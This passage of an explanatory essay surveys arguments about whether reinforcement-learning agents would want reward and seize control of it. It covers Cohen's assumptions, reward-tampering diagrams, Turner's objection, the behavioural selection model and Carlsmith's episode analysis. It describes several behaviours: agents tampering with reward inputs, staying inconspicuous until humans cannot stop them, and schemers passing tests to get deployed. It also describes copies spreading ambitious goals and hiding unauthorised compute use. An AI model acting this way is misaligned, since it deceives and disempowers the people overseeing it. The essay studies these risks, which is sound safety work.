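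One interviewer suggested showing the agent a few pieces of paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that people would need a signal, such as a button, to tell it this. The agent could then believe that its reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This version of the camera hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and Cohen thought it might be worth investigating whether enough such complications would make an agent ignore the hypothesis.

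Once the agent has rejected the box hypothesis, it tries to maximise the number that the camera records. It could tape a 1 over the lens or edit the memory cell that stores the reward, but either would work only until somebody noticed and switched the agent off. Cohen therefore expects a capable agent to do nothing conspicuous until people can no longer stop it.

The magic box measures perfectly what people want, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem. Even a perfect measure has to reach the agent through a physical process, and the agent may be able to interfere with that process. Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

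### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Assumptions 1 to 4 are meant to show that the agent would want to control its reward, and Assumptions 5 and 6 are meant to show that it could do so even if people resisted.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent "will do at least human-level hypothesis generation" about its unknown environment. Cohen argues that an AI therapist, for example, could hardly outperform a human one without forming hypotheses about why a patient is depressed. The strongest objection is that an agent might do its job well without thinking about reward, as a chess program could. Or it might understand where its reward comes from and still pursue something else. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after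 another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what earns points in each game and then pursue that. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to find it useful elsewhere. Critics deny that real training produces agents that pursue reward in this general way.

Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent planning under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. Cohen showed that this could fail by designing a theoretical agent that avoids unfamiliar actions because it assumes they will turn out badly. Developers also train AI systems to stay close to human behaviour for ordinary commercial reasons, which might break the assumption by accident. But Cohen thinks it is hard to be extremely competent while choosing badly what to learn about, and he expects imitating humans to become much less useful once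 other methods generally outperform humans.

Assumption 3 is that an advanced agent, before it sees any evidence, is unlikely to be heavily biased towards the box hypothesis and against the camera hypothesis. In some settings such a bias seems natural. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than an explanation involving a planet with a computer that records who won. AIXI halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to write it down, so a hypothesis that takes 20 more bits starts out about a million times less likely. With the same $g$ of 0.1, a test that loses 1 unit of reward would then be worthwhile only if the agent had more than ten million periods left.

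Cohen argues that most economically useful agents have to understand the real world, including cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis adds little to what they already have to understand. People can sometimes turn a valuable problem into a small artificial one, as they did with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he thinks a very advanced agent would be better than people at finding such problems, so its owners would have little reason to confine it to one. This argument is strongest for general-purpose agents. It doesn't establish how much useful work people could get from systems that know only about proteins or chess.

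Under Assumption 4, both hypotheses predict that the agent would lose little reward by running an experiment to tell them apart. Cohen argues that anyone who denies this has to claim that no such experiment exists, which is hard to show when the agent is cleverer than its critics. His best-developed exception is an agent that cares only about reward over a short period, since even a brief test would take up much of that period. An agent that stops learning would also have no use for a test. But Cohen doesn't expect many developers to give up continual learning, and thinks many will want agents that plan for the long term. He says less about the risk that someone notices the test. If people would shut the agent down for putting a piece of paper in front of the camera, the agent would lose little reward only if it could run the test without anyone finding out.

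Assumption 5 is that if nobody can conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. As a general principle, this is the most contestable of the six, because people often can't prove that something is impossible but still have little reason to think it can be done. Cohen agrees that taking over the world seems hard and that a merely human-level AI probably couldn't do it. He makes an exception for an agent sealed in a room, because he thinks people could prove that it couldn't take over. He doesn't expect many developers to go to that trouble unless the law requires it.

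Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. The game here is the contest with humans for control of resources. Cohen's essay uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean capable enough to take over the world, so the assumption is close to being true by definition. One might doubt that intelligence would decide the contest, since humans begin with the power stations, the weapons and possibly other AI systems on their side. Under Cohen's definition, that is a doubt about whether anyone will ever build such an agent. Cohen doesn't say when that might happen, but in the interview he found it plausible that it would take another 80 years.

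The essay also gives Cohen's estimates of how likely each assumption is to fail for some share of very advanced agents. These estimates are deliberately optimistic and apply to a future in which at least ten groups run such agents without trying to avoid the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Cohen's optimistic probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forms hypotheses at least as well as humans | At least 5% | 10% |
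| 2. Learns and plans rationally | At least 40% | 40% |
| 3. Has no large bias against the camera hypothesis | At least 35% | 25% |
| 4. Can test the hypotheses cheaply | At least 30% | 30% |
| 5. Has some possible way to succeed | At least 10% | 15% |
| 6. Can beat humans if winning is possible | At least 1% | 5% |

A single dangerous agent could be enough for a catastrophe, so the most important question is whether every such agent breaks at least one assumption. Cohen put the chance that they all do at 10%. He then added the chances that laws, governments or others would stop such agents, or that nobody would build them carelessly, and estimated the chance of survival at 61% at most. These figures are his own judgements, and most of the 61% comes from his guesses about politics and enforcement.

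### From tampering to disempowerment

In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter connect the six assumptions to food and energy, which the assumptions themselves don't mention. An agent that controls its camera could still lose it to asteroids, cosmic rays or people, and can always use more energy to reduce those risks. They expect it to build a fortress around the camera and compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that people would have no energy left to grow food.

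In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise its probability of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, and so will do it. The improvement of $9 \times 10^{-7}$ adds about 0.9 years of maximum reward in expectation. This is a tiny fraction of what the agent already expects, but a pure reward-maximiser has no other use for the energy needed to obtain it.

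The calculation changes if getting the extra energy is itself risky. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would take away a full year of maximum reward on average, which is more than the 0.9 years the agent would gain. Cohen similarly says that an agent almost certain of its reward would be reluctant to take its own computer apart, in case something went wrong. So even if more security is always worth something, the agent would pursue it only if it could do so without creating a bigger danger.

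This affects the two parts of the conclusion differently. People who can switch the agent off threaten nearly all its future reward, so it gains a great deal by disempowering them. Taking their remaining farmland might gain it almost nothing, but it would also risk almost nothing, because by then people could not fight back. Cotra's point that secure AI systems would give up little by leaving the Earth alone doesn't show that they would leave it alone, because an agent that cares only about reward has a reason to avoid even a very small loss of it. A slight concern for people could be enough to outweigh that loss.

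Limiting each reward doesn't solve the problem by itself. The magic box never shows more than 1, but the agent still wants to make that 1 more certain. A limit on the lifetime total would help more. If the agent valued a total of 100 as much as a total of 1,000, it would have reason to protect its reward only until it reached 100.

Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, weakens the argument that an agent would seize everything more than it weakens the argument that it would remove human control. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 per period, all the reward after the thousandth period makes up only about 0.004% of the discounted total. The agent then has little reason to protect itself against a distant asteroid, but people who might switch it off next week are still a serious problem for it.

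To see when discounting would also make a takeover unattractive, suppose that the agent earns $h$ per period if it cooperates. Preparing to take control lasts $d$ periods, during which it earns $c$ less than $h$, and the attempt is certain to succeed and pays 1 per period from then on. The agent gains by taking control if

$$\gamma^d (1 - h) > (1 - \gamma^d)\, c$$

With $h = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, this requires $\gamma^d$ to be above one half. The preparation can therefore take at most 6 periods at $\gamma = 0.9$, 68 at 0.99, and 692 at 0.999. A small change in how much the agent discounts future reward can decide whether a slow plan is worth starting. The model leaves out the plan's chance of failure, which would lower these limits.

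With the same numbers, an agent that values all rewards equally up to a fixed date, and none afterwards, has to finish preparing before half its time is up. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent that cares only about the next hour behaving this way, because an hour is very little time to take over the world. But the agent might be able to stop the clock that ends the hour, in which case what matters is how quickly it could do that.

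A deadline removes the incentive completely only if the agent cannot affect its reward through the outside world before the deadline. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a theoretical agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so by the time the agent could influence anything outside, it has already received all the reward it is trying to maximize.

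### Tracing the paths to reward

In Cohen's argument, the agent interferes because interfering gets it reward. Everitt and colleagues developed a way to use causal influence diagrams to check whether an agent could gain reward this way in a given setup. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for something it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow leads into a decision and shows what the agent knows when it decides.

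An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase its reward. On the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the thing in question, to a reward. The absence of such a path rules out an instrumental goal, but the presence of one doesn't prove that the goal exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

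For the battery company, the square is what the system does during the quarter and the diamond is the managers' score. The circles include the batteries themselves, the measurements in the database and the standards that the managers use for scoring. Three paths lead to the score:

| Path | How the system could use it | Kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| actions → batteries → measurements → score | Improve the batteries | The intended work |
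| actions → measurements → score | Forge the test results | Tampering with the reward function's inputs |
| actions → scoring standards → score | Rewrite the standards, or threaten the managers into lowering them | Tampering with the reward function |

The reward function is whatever turns information into a score, which here means the managers and their standards. An agent can tamper with the function's inputs, which gives honest managers false information, or with the function itself, which changes how they score the information they have. The delusion box is a case of input tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention two examples of tampering with the function: rats that pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, and an imaginary agent that writes its own software update to replace its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

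Cohen has called tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for agents that plan using a model of the world. If designers give such an agent a fixed reward function, it doesn't need to model that function as something it could change. Cohen sees the real danger as interference with the observations from which the agent learns how well it is doing. The disagreement matters less at the battery company, where the system has to learn from experience what makes the managers give high scores, and could discover that both threats and forged data work.

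Suppose nobody measures how long the batteries last in customers' hands until after the quarter ends. The managers may care about battery life more than anything else, but no path in the diagram leads from it to this quarter's score, so the system can't raise that score by making the batteries last longer. The diagram also shows why the system wouldn't falsify a pilot experiment that only it sees. The result can affect the score only through the system's own later decisions, so the system's only reason to influence the experiment is to make the result more informative.

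The managers' power to switch the system off can be added to the diagram as another circle. If only this quarter's score counts toward the system's reward, and the managers can't switch it off until the quarter is over, no path runs from their power to its reward. If later quarters count too, a path runs from the system's actions through the managers' power to later scores. Disempowering the managers can then be a means to reward, although the diagram doesn't show whether the system could succeed or whether the gain would be worth the risk.

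The company could try to remove the path from the system's actions to the measurements by denying the system access to the database. But if the system could still persuade a technician to change an entry, the path would remain, even if no one at the company had thought of it.

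## The objection that training does not make AI systems want reward

Cotra's story and the formal arguments are both about systems that pursue reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training probably won't produce such systems, and Sam Ringer restated the core of the argument in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022). Both writers accept that reward changes how a system behaves, but deny that this makes the system want reward.

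Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both. At the battery company, such a system would rather have a score of 10 and no new battery than a new battery and a score of 0. A system that would choose the battery instead is not a reward optimiser, even if it scores 10 every quarter.

### What reward does to a network

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the training process updates the network after an action like this:

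$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The term after $R$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely. The reward $R$ only scales the change, so the network doesn't have to receive it as an input or represent it.

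Ringer imagines what training would be like for a conscious model. It wakes up with no memories, does some things and blacks out. Then it wakes up again, slightly more inclined to do some things than others. It never sees a reward. Ringer compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest, and thinks this is closer than the comparison people often make to training a dog with biscuits. The breeding eventually produces dogs that sit on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. Designers can show a model its reward, as one reader pointed out, but common methods don't require it.

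Turner's example is someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain. This reward strengthens the thoughts that led the person to eat the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", but it doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. If the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would get stronger too, and they might gradually come to care about reward itself.

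Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid being misled by it. Suppose a robot that puts away rubbish learns that pressing a certain button would update its network and make it more likely to press the button again. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want that, since its training has only ever strengthened thoughts about rubbish.

### What the coin leaves open

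Ringer illustrates the problem with an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right. Training had strengthened "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, because both produced the same behavior on the training levels.

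An invented version with numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that a system can go left or right, and that three drives affect its choice. One favours wherever the coin is, one always favours right, and one favours whichever direction the system thinks will earn reward. The probability of going right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \pm w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{right}} \pm w_{\text{reward}}$$

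Each $w$ is the strength of a drive, with a plus sign if the drive favours right and a minus sign if it favours left. While the coin is on the right, all three signs are plus, and every update adds the same amount to all three strengths.

If the drives all start at 0 and training continues until $z = 5$, each drive has a strength of about 1.67 and the system goes right 99% of the time. If the coin is then moved to the left, the coin drive and the reward drive both favour left, so the system goes right only 16% of the time. But if the habit of going right had started at 2, training would have reached $z = 5$ with the habit at 3 and the other two drives at 1, and the system would still go right 73% of the time after the coin moved. The two systems got the same reward for the same behaviour, and differed only in how strong the habit was before training.

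Moving the coin to the left doesn't distinguish a system that wants coins from one that wants reward, because both go left. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to stop rewarding the system for getting coins, or offer reward without a coin.

### Why training might never get as far as reward

Mathematical proofs show that some reinforcement learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner replies that the conditions these proofs need don't hold in the real world. One such method, value iteration, estimates how good every situation is and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. If cocaine on the other side of the world gave enough reward, the high value would eventually reach the learner's present situation, and it would set off to get the cocaine. People don't work like this, and an AI system that tried every action at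 least once would soon destroy itself. A real system may therefore never try tampering with its reward, in which case training can't reinforce tampering.

Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealised agent behind the formal arguments, would kill everyone and then give itself reward forever. But AIXI maximises reward because its designer defined it that way, and Turner knows of no reason to think real training produces anything similar.

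A common response is that developers select systems for high reward, so they should get systems that pursue it. Turner says the same argument would wrongly imply that people's goal is to pass on their genes, since evolution selected them for doing so. Cotra also noted that evolution did not give people this goal. Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

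A clever system might avoid reward to protect its existing goals. If a robot cares about putting rubbish away and understands how training works, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead. It would then put away less rubbish, so it leaves the button alone. This works only if the robot acquires its other goals before it learns to care about the button, so Turner advises keeping the button away from it until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

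Turner qualified his position even in 2022. He expected capable systems to care about reward to some extent, as many people do, but not as their main motive. He noted that training on very varied tasks might favour thinking about reward, because it helps with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, while most habits help with only one. He hadn't yet analysed systems that learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning starts, as today's language models do. A later note limits the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the world. Some critics consider this class narrow and outdated, and say it excludes systems such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

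### What would be left of the takeover arguments

If Turner and Ringer are right, the arguments of Cotra and Cohen lack support for their premise that AI systems would want reward. The threshold formulas are still mathematically valid, but they compare amounts of reward, and a system that doesn't want reward wouldn't decide on that basis. Ringer had been certain that models would play the training game, but after this change in perspective thought they could do so only if training first made them pursue goals of some kind.

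Ringer describes two dangers that don't depend on an AI system wanting reward. In one, raters approve of a misleading answer because they don't know it is misleading, and training strengthens whatever produced it. In the other, training produces a system with a goal of its own that closely matches what the raters approve of, and the system finds that deceiving them serves this goal.

In a remark included in Turner's own essay, Quintin Pope says that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. This supports part of the takeover argument, because the system would then have a reason to disempower whoever controls its training, even if it cared only about rubbish. As with Cotra's comparison to aliens, the system's goals would have to extend far enough into the future for other people's changes to its values to matter.

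The objection also affects how developers should choose rewards. Turner thinks they should ask what kinds of thinking each reward would strengthen, and that it is a mistake to search for a reward that is safe to maximise. Safety would depend on finding such a reward if systems maximised reward.

### Cohen's reply

Cohen responded to both essays in the Hear This Idea interview. He suggested avoiding the word "reward" and returned to his example of an agent that plays unfamiliar video games. The agent has to learn what success means from something it observes, such as the score, and it could interfere with that observation. An assistant might treat hearing "perfect, that's great" as the sign that it has done well, and could then try to make its microphone pick up those words even if no satisfied person had said them.

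Part of the disagreement is about words. Cohen would say that a chess program "believes reward comes from winning", while someone else would say that it just wants to win, and he thinks these mean the same thing. He asks why training would leave a general-purpose agent so sure of that one explanation for its reward. In the coin game, a capable agent that found the coin on the left should try whichever direction seemed most plausible, see what happened and adjust. An agent that can't do this is bad at testing hypotheses, and Cohen expects that to limit how capable it can become. He acknowledges that the agents in some of these experiments may no longer have been receiving rewards, and so had nothing to learn from.

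He also thinks the comparison with evolution is weak. Evolution is slow and can test a trait only on people who have it. Sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to change what people want. A reinforcement learning method that has a model of the world can train a system on situations that have never happened, including ones where an old habit stops earning reward.

Cohen's reply shows that a capable system has good reasons to learn what produces reward, but not that it will want reward. One critic gave the example of a monk who works out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen answered that the deeper motive doesn't matter. He said we can predict that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, even without knowing why he wanted to go in. The critic replied that people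 who enjoy getting high scores usually don't want points from cheating. So Cohen's argument works for systems that count any high score they observe as success, however it came about. Training could produce such systems, but it could also produce ones that regard some ways of getting a high score as cheating, and his argument doesn't work for those.

### Graders' mistakes

Cotra expects training to favour a strategy that tracks reward over one that ignores it wherever the two lead to different actions. Turner's red object always comes with reward, but real graders make mistakes, and a system that just does its job misses out on reward each time they do.

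The coin example shows both how strong this pressure can be and how it can fail. Consider the system whose three drives all have a strength of 1.67. On some new levels, the grader mistakenly rewards only going left to a painted coin, while the real coin is on the right. If the system knows about the mistake, its reward drive favours left and the other two favour right, so it goes left 16% of the time. With a reward of 1 and a step size $\alpha$ of 1, going left and being rewarded once raises the reward drive to about 2.5 and cuts the other two to about 0.83. The system then goes left on 70% of these levels.

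If earlier training had instead given the coin drive and the habit of going right a strength of 5 each, the system would try the painted coin only about once in 4,000 attempts, and training could easily end before the first try. One reader of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* made a related point about selection, which is that training changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach a very high-scoring system if everything in between scores badly.

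Cotra's argument is therefore stronger the more often graders make mistakes, the better the system understands them and the more it explores. All three could increase as companies train on harder tasks. But a grader's mistake doesn't have to make the system want reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a system that loses reward for refusing to write an answer directly into its code to pass a faulty test. Training might lead it to believe that the developers wanted it to do this. It would then behave in training like a system that wants reward, but it might stop if the developers convinced it that they didn't want such answers.

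### The behavioural selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris combined these arguments in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They start from "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI system that affect what it does, such as a habit of adding a closing bracket or a desire for power. They argue that a pattern tends to gain influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it.

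Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. A chain of causes runs like this:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence after deployment → long-term results

"Influence after deployment" means how much the pattern still affects the system's behaviour once people are using it. A system can aim at any point on the chain. One with narrow drives aims at points before reward, such as passing tests or pleasing the reward model. A reward-seeker aims at reward. A schemer aims at the far end, such as long-term power, and has to earn reward on the way there. This is why systems with different motives can all do well in training. A system that wants only to write correct code does slightly worse, because it gives up reward whenever a test is faulty.

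Training finds some motives more easily than others, so we can't predict which motive a system will have just from how well each one fits this selection. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem to Bayesian reasoning, which combines how plausible a hypothesis was at the start with how well it fits the evidence.

| Motive | Fit with selection | Why training might favour it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
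| Reward-seeking | Highest, if reward alone decides what survives | One goal covers every task | Working out what earns reward is slower than following a habit |
| Scheming | Highest, unless the system risks its position to pursue its goal in other ways | Many different long-term goals lead to it | It needs extra reasoning, and misjudging a test can expose it |
| A mixture of narrow drives | Highest, if the drives suit all the training tasks | Habits are fast and reliable | Habits help less with new kinds of task |
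| What the developers intended | Lower wherever the grader makes mistakes | Developers make it prominent through instructions and examples | Training favours anything that exploits the mistakes |

The starting point and the fit both affect how long reward-seeking takes to catch up with the developers' intended motive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reward-seeking begins with a thousandth of the intended motive's influence and gains on it by 1% in each round of training. It would catch up after about 700 rounds. If it gained by only 0.1% per round, it would need about 7,000. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to go on long enough to produce perfectly adapted systems. Many current models finish training without discovering hacks that would have earned reward, and stay closer to how they behaved before reinforcement learning than perfectly adapted systems would.

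Whether training produces reward-seeking or narrow drives depends largely on how varied the training is. If a system keeps meeting new kinds of task, it often has no suitable habit but may be able to work out what the grader will reward, and training strengthens that ability each time. If developers use only a handful of ways to calculate reward, one drive for each could be enough. As an example of a mixture, Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that Anthropic researchers found cared about reward hacking when coding but behaved as intended in conversation.

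Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to think reward-seeking is more likely than scheming. A schemer has to check whether earning reward still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes in training, the check never changes the system's behaviour and may gradually disappear, leaving a system that just seeks reward.

Developers also select systems by testing them before release. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency, whereas a schemer may refuse in order to get deployed. Careful testing could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers behind.

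The model can't predict a system's final motives from a single diagram if each change to the system depends heavily on earlier changes, as Turner's idea of early goals protecting themselves suggests. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen also says that the model leaves out what happens when AI systems reflect on their own motives, which might turn out to be the main influence on those motives.

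### What has changed since 2022

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He no longer endorses his argument that systems won't know about reward early in reinforcement learning, because language models have already learned about it from text by then. That text also includes many descriptions of AI systems that pursue reward, and the models might imitate those systems.

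He doesn't think the reward hacking of recent years refutes his view. Nearly all of it involves passing a task in an unintended way, such as writing the expected answers into the code, and a system can do this without caring about the reward signal. Under the stricter test he proposes, ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward, would have to produce a system that chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and that tried to influence the reward signal itself.

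The last condition may be stricter than the takeover arguments need. Cotra's Alex could seize control because it wanted people's approval, without caring about any number on a computer. One researcher who accepts much of Turner's view thinks models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense that can include tampering with the code that tests them. A more capable system with that motive might be dangerous for much the same reasons as a reward optimiser.

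Both sides agree that good behaviour in training reveals little about a model's motive. The model's written reasoning doesn't establish its motive either. If it writes that it wants a higher reward, it may care about reward, but it may also be using the word loosely, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or treating reward as a means to something else.

Tests are more informative when the motives lead to different actions. If developers convince a system that the grader now rewards something new and pointless, a reward-seeker should switch to it immediately, even in an unfamiliar kind of task. A system with narrow drives should keep its old habits until training changes them. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues use this difference. However, a schemer that believed it was still in training might also switch.

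## The objection that reward-seekers would be short-sighted and cheap to satisfy

Turner and Ringer doubt that training produces systems that want reward. Even if it does, such a system might not want to take over the world. Its developers can give it reward with almost no effort, and a system that wants a high score this afternoon may not care what happens next year.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out much of this objection. Carlsmith worries most about schemers, which behave well in training so that they can gain power later. He worries less about systems that want only reward on the current episode, although he expects them to seize control of their reward too if they get the chance and would benefit from it. In a series of 2026 posts for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen agrees that reward-seekers are safer than schemers, but describes four ways in which they could still cause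 humans to lose control.

### Why not just change the score?

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made the objection jokingly in a tweet. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is "harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, contrasts this with Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how much work that was and make itself stop caring about paperclips. The post also cites a similar idea in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, where clever machines consider whether it is easier to do a job or to get out of it, and some play stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

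The theorem has no proof, and the word "bother" implies that effort is unpleasant. People would rather go to the beach than build factories because work is tiring. A system that cares only about reward has no reason to avoid hard work unless the work reduces its reward.

Bach is right that an AI that can edit its score doesn't need factories. But editing works only until somebody notices, which is why Cohen expects a capable agent to wait until people can't stop it. How much this matters depends on how long the system wants the high score to last. Suppose the battery company's system changes its score to 10 on the last evening of the quarter, and training uses the changed score overnight. If the system cares only about that quarter, it has everything it wants by morning, so it has no reason to fight the managers when they find out. If it cares about the next forty quarters, the managers can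 still take away nearly all its reward, so it does have a reason to fight them.

A system could also end up with a long horizon by accident. Carlsmith imagines one that wants a number in a database never to change. The number might record only an hour's work, but someone could edit it at any later time, so the system has a reason to hold on to power indefinitely. He warns that developers could encourage this by revising old scores. Shulman saw a similar danger in Cotra's scenario.

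### How far ahead the system looks

In the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, training strengthens each action in proportion to its return. This is the discounted sum of the score at that step and all later scores in the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for the total reward $R$, which is the return of the first action. Later actions get no credit for scores that came before them.

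Suppose that the battery company's managers give a score every month, that $\gamma$ is 0.9, and that the system normally scores 8. It could spend the first month making itself impossible to overrule. Its score would drop to 5 that month, return to 8 in the second, and be 10 from then on. The plan loses 3 points in the first month. It gains 2 points in the third month, worth 1.62 after discounting, and 2 more in the fourth, worth 1.46. The plan therefore lowers the return over a three-month episode but raises it very slightly over a four-month one.

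Carlsmith makes the same point about calendar time. If no takeover could succeed for at least six months, a system whose episodes are shorter than that gains nothing by working towards one. He thinks people are often too quick to assume that a system that wants the reward that training pushes it towards also wants as much reward as possible for all time. He says Cotra's essay isn't clear enough about the difference.

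A system might also learn to want something other than reward on the episode. Mallen points out that it could want a high return for its current action, or want to stay in use after training, whatever its reward. Both are kinds of fitness-seeking, since they also lead to good performance in training. A system that wants a high return for its current action still values later scores, because they are part of that return, but it doesn't care whether training strengthens its other actions.

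Language models usually get one score at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action in the task then has the same return, so a system that cares only about the return for a single action behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. The difference could matter during a takeover, because taking over in a single action would be nearly impossible. Once the system controlled the scores, it could give its current action the maximum and the earlier ones nothing.

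The table compares both with a system that cares about all future episodes. Carlsmith would count that system as a schemer if it behaved well now to gain power later.

| What the system cares about | When taking control would pay | How it regards other copies |
|---|---|---|
| The return of one action | When enough other actions help, and it can expect a share of the reward | As strangers |
| The reward for one episode | When the whole plan fits into the episode, or other episodes help | As strangers, unless they share its reward |
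| Reward in all future episodes | When the gain over the whole future outweighs the risk | As allies, if it counts their reward as its own |

Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training can directly punish a system for ignoring consequences, so developers can't make a system short-sighted just by calling a short piece of work an episode. Training that ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, for example, could never have directly punished a system for ignoring consequences more than six months away. The system might still come to care about them, much as some people care about the next trillion years even though evolution never selected anyone for doing so.

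Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a game in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, taking the point is better. If training credits today's action with tomorrow's score, discounted by a factor $\gamma$, giving is better whenever $10\gamma$ is more than 1. Krueger and colleagues tried a game like this in 2020 with very simple agents. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which uses the kind of update Turner discusses, taught them to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, sometimes taught them to give points away, even though the researchers had set it to ignore rewards from future days. Of five agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, two gave points away almost 90% of the time. He thinks this happened because an agent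 that usually gives points away also usually receives them from the day before, so giving becomes associated with high scores.

These agents were far simpler than a language model, and the effect appeared only with certain settings. The result still shows that developers need to check what their training method rewards rather than rely on what they call an episode. Choosing between trained systems can also favour those that plan further ahead. If developers trained 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and kept whichever did best in the last game, they would favour agents that sacrificed earlier games to prepare for it. In some cases, Carlsmith expects this selection pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from training itself.

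For language models, an episode can be shorter or longer than one conversation. If developers give a model a separate reward for admitting that it cheated, Mallen counts the admission as an episode of its own. If they give many conversations one shared reward for the success of a project, the whole project is an episode. A system rewarded after a single training exercise is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone, but a system that treats its entire deployment as one episode might have plenty of time.

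Companies have commercial reasons to train systems on long tasks. For this reason, Carlsmith worries about goals like making money for a company over the next year, but he thinks much useful AI safety research may not need such long horizons.

### A modest motive may not last

Short episodes help only as long as the system keeps caring about them. Mallen uses "instability" for the risk that a more ambitious goal takes over while the system is in use. One copy might develop such a goal by chance, or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task. It might also realise that nobody is scoring it any more, and then carry on as if it were still in training or fall back on other drives. Or it might reconsider what it wants, with results that are hard to predict.

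The new goal could then spread, because copies share notes, memory files and code. A copy with a long-term goal benefits from recruiting other copies, while a copy that wants a high score today has little reason to make tomorrow's copies want the same thing. The long-term goal might need to arise only once. If it arose independently in one out of every 100,000 tasks, there would be a 95% chance of at least one case in 300,000 tasks. Whether it then spread would depend on what the copies could pass to each other and who was monitoring them.

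Mallen's example of a trait that spread is a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. This shows that an odd trait can spread between conversations, but it is much weaker evidence that a plan could, since each copy would have to reason about the plan and decide to follow it.

Mallen also sees a serious risk of ambitious goals emerging in copies that run unmonitored on computing power they accessed without the company's knowledge. Such a copy has already acted against its developers, and may see covering this up as the obvious next step. But a reward-seeking copy that knows nobody is watching probably also knows that nobody will train it, so it is unclear why it would help the copy that started it.

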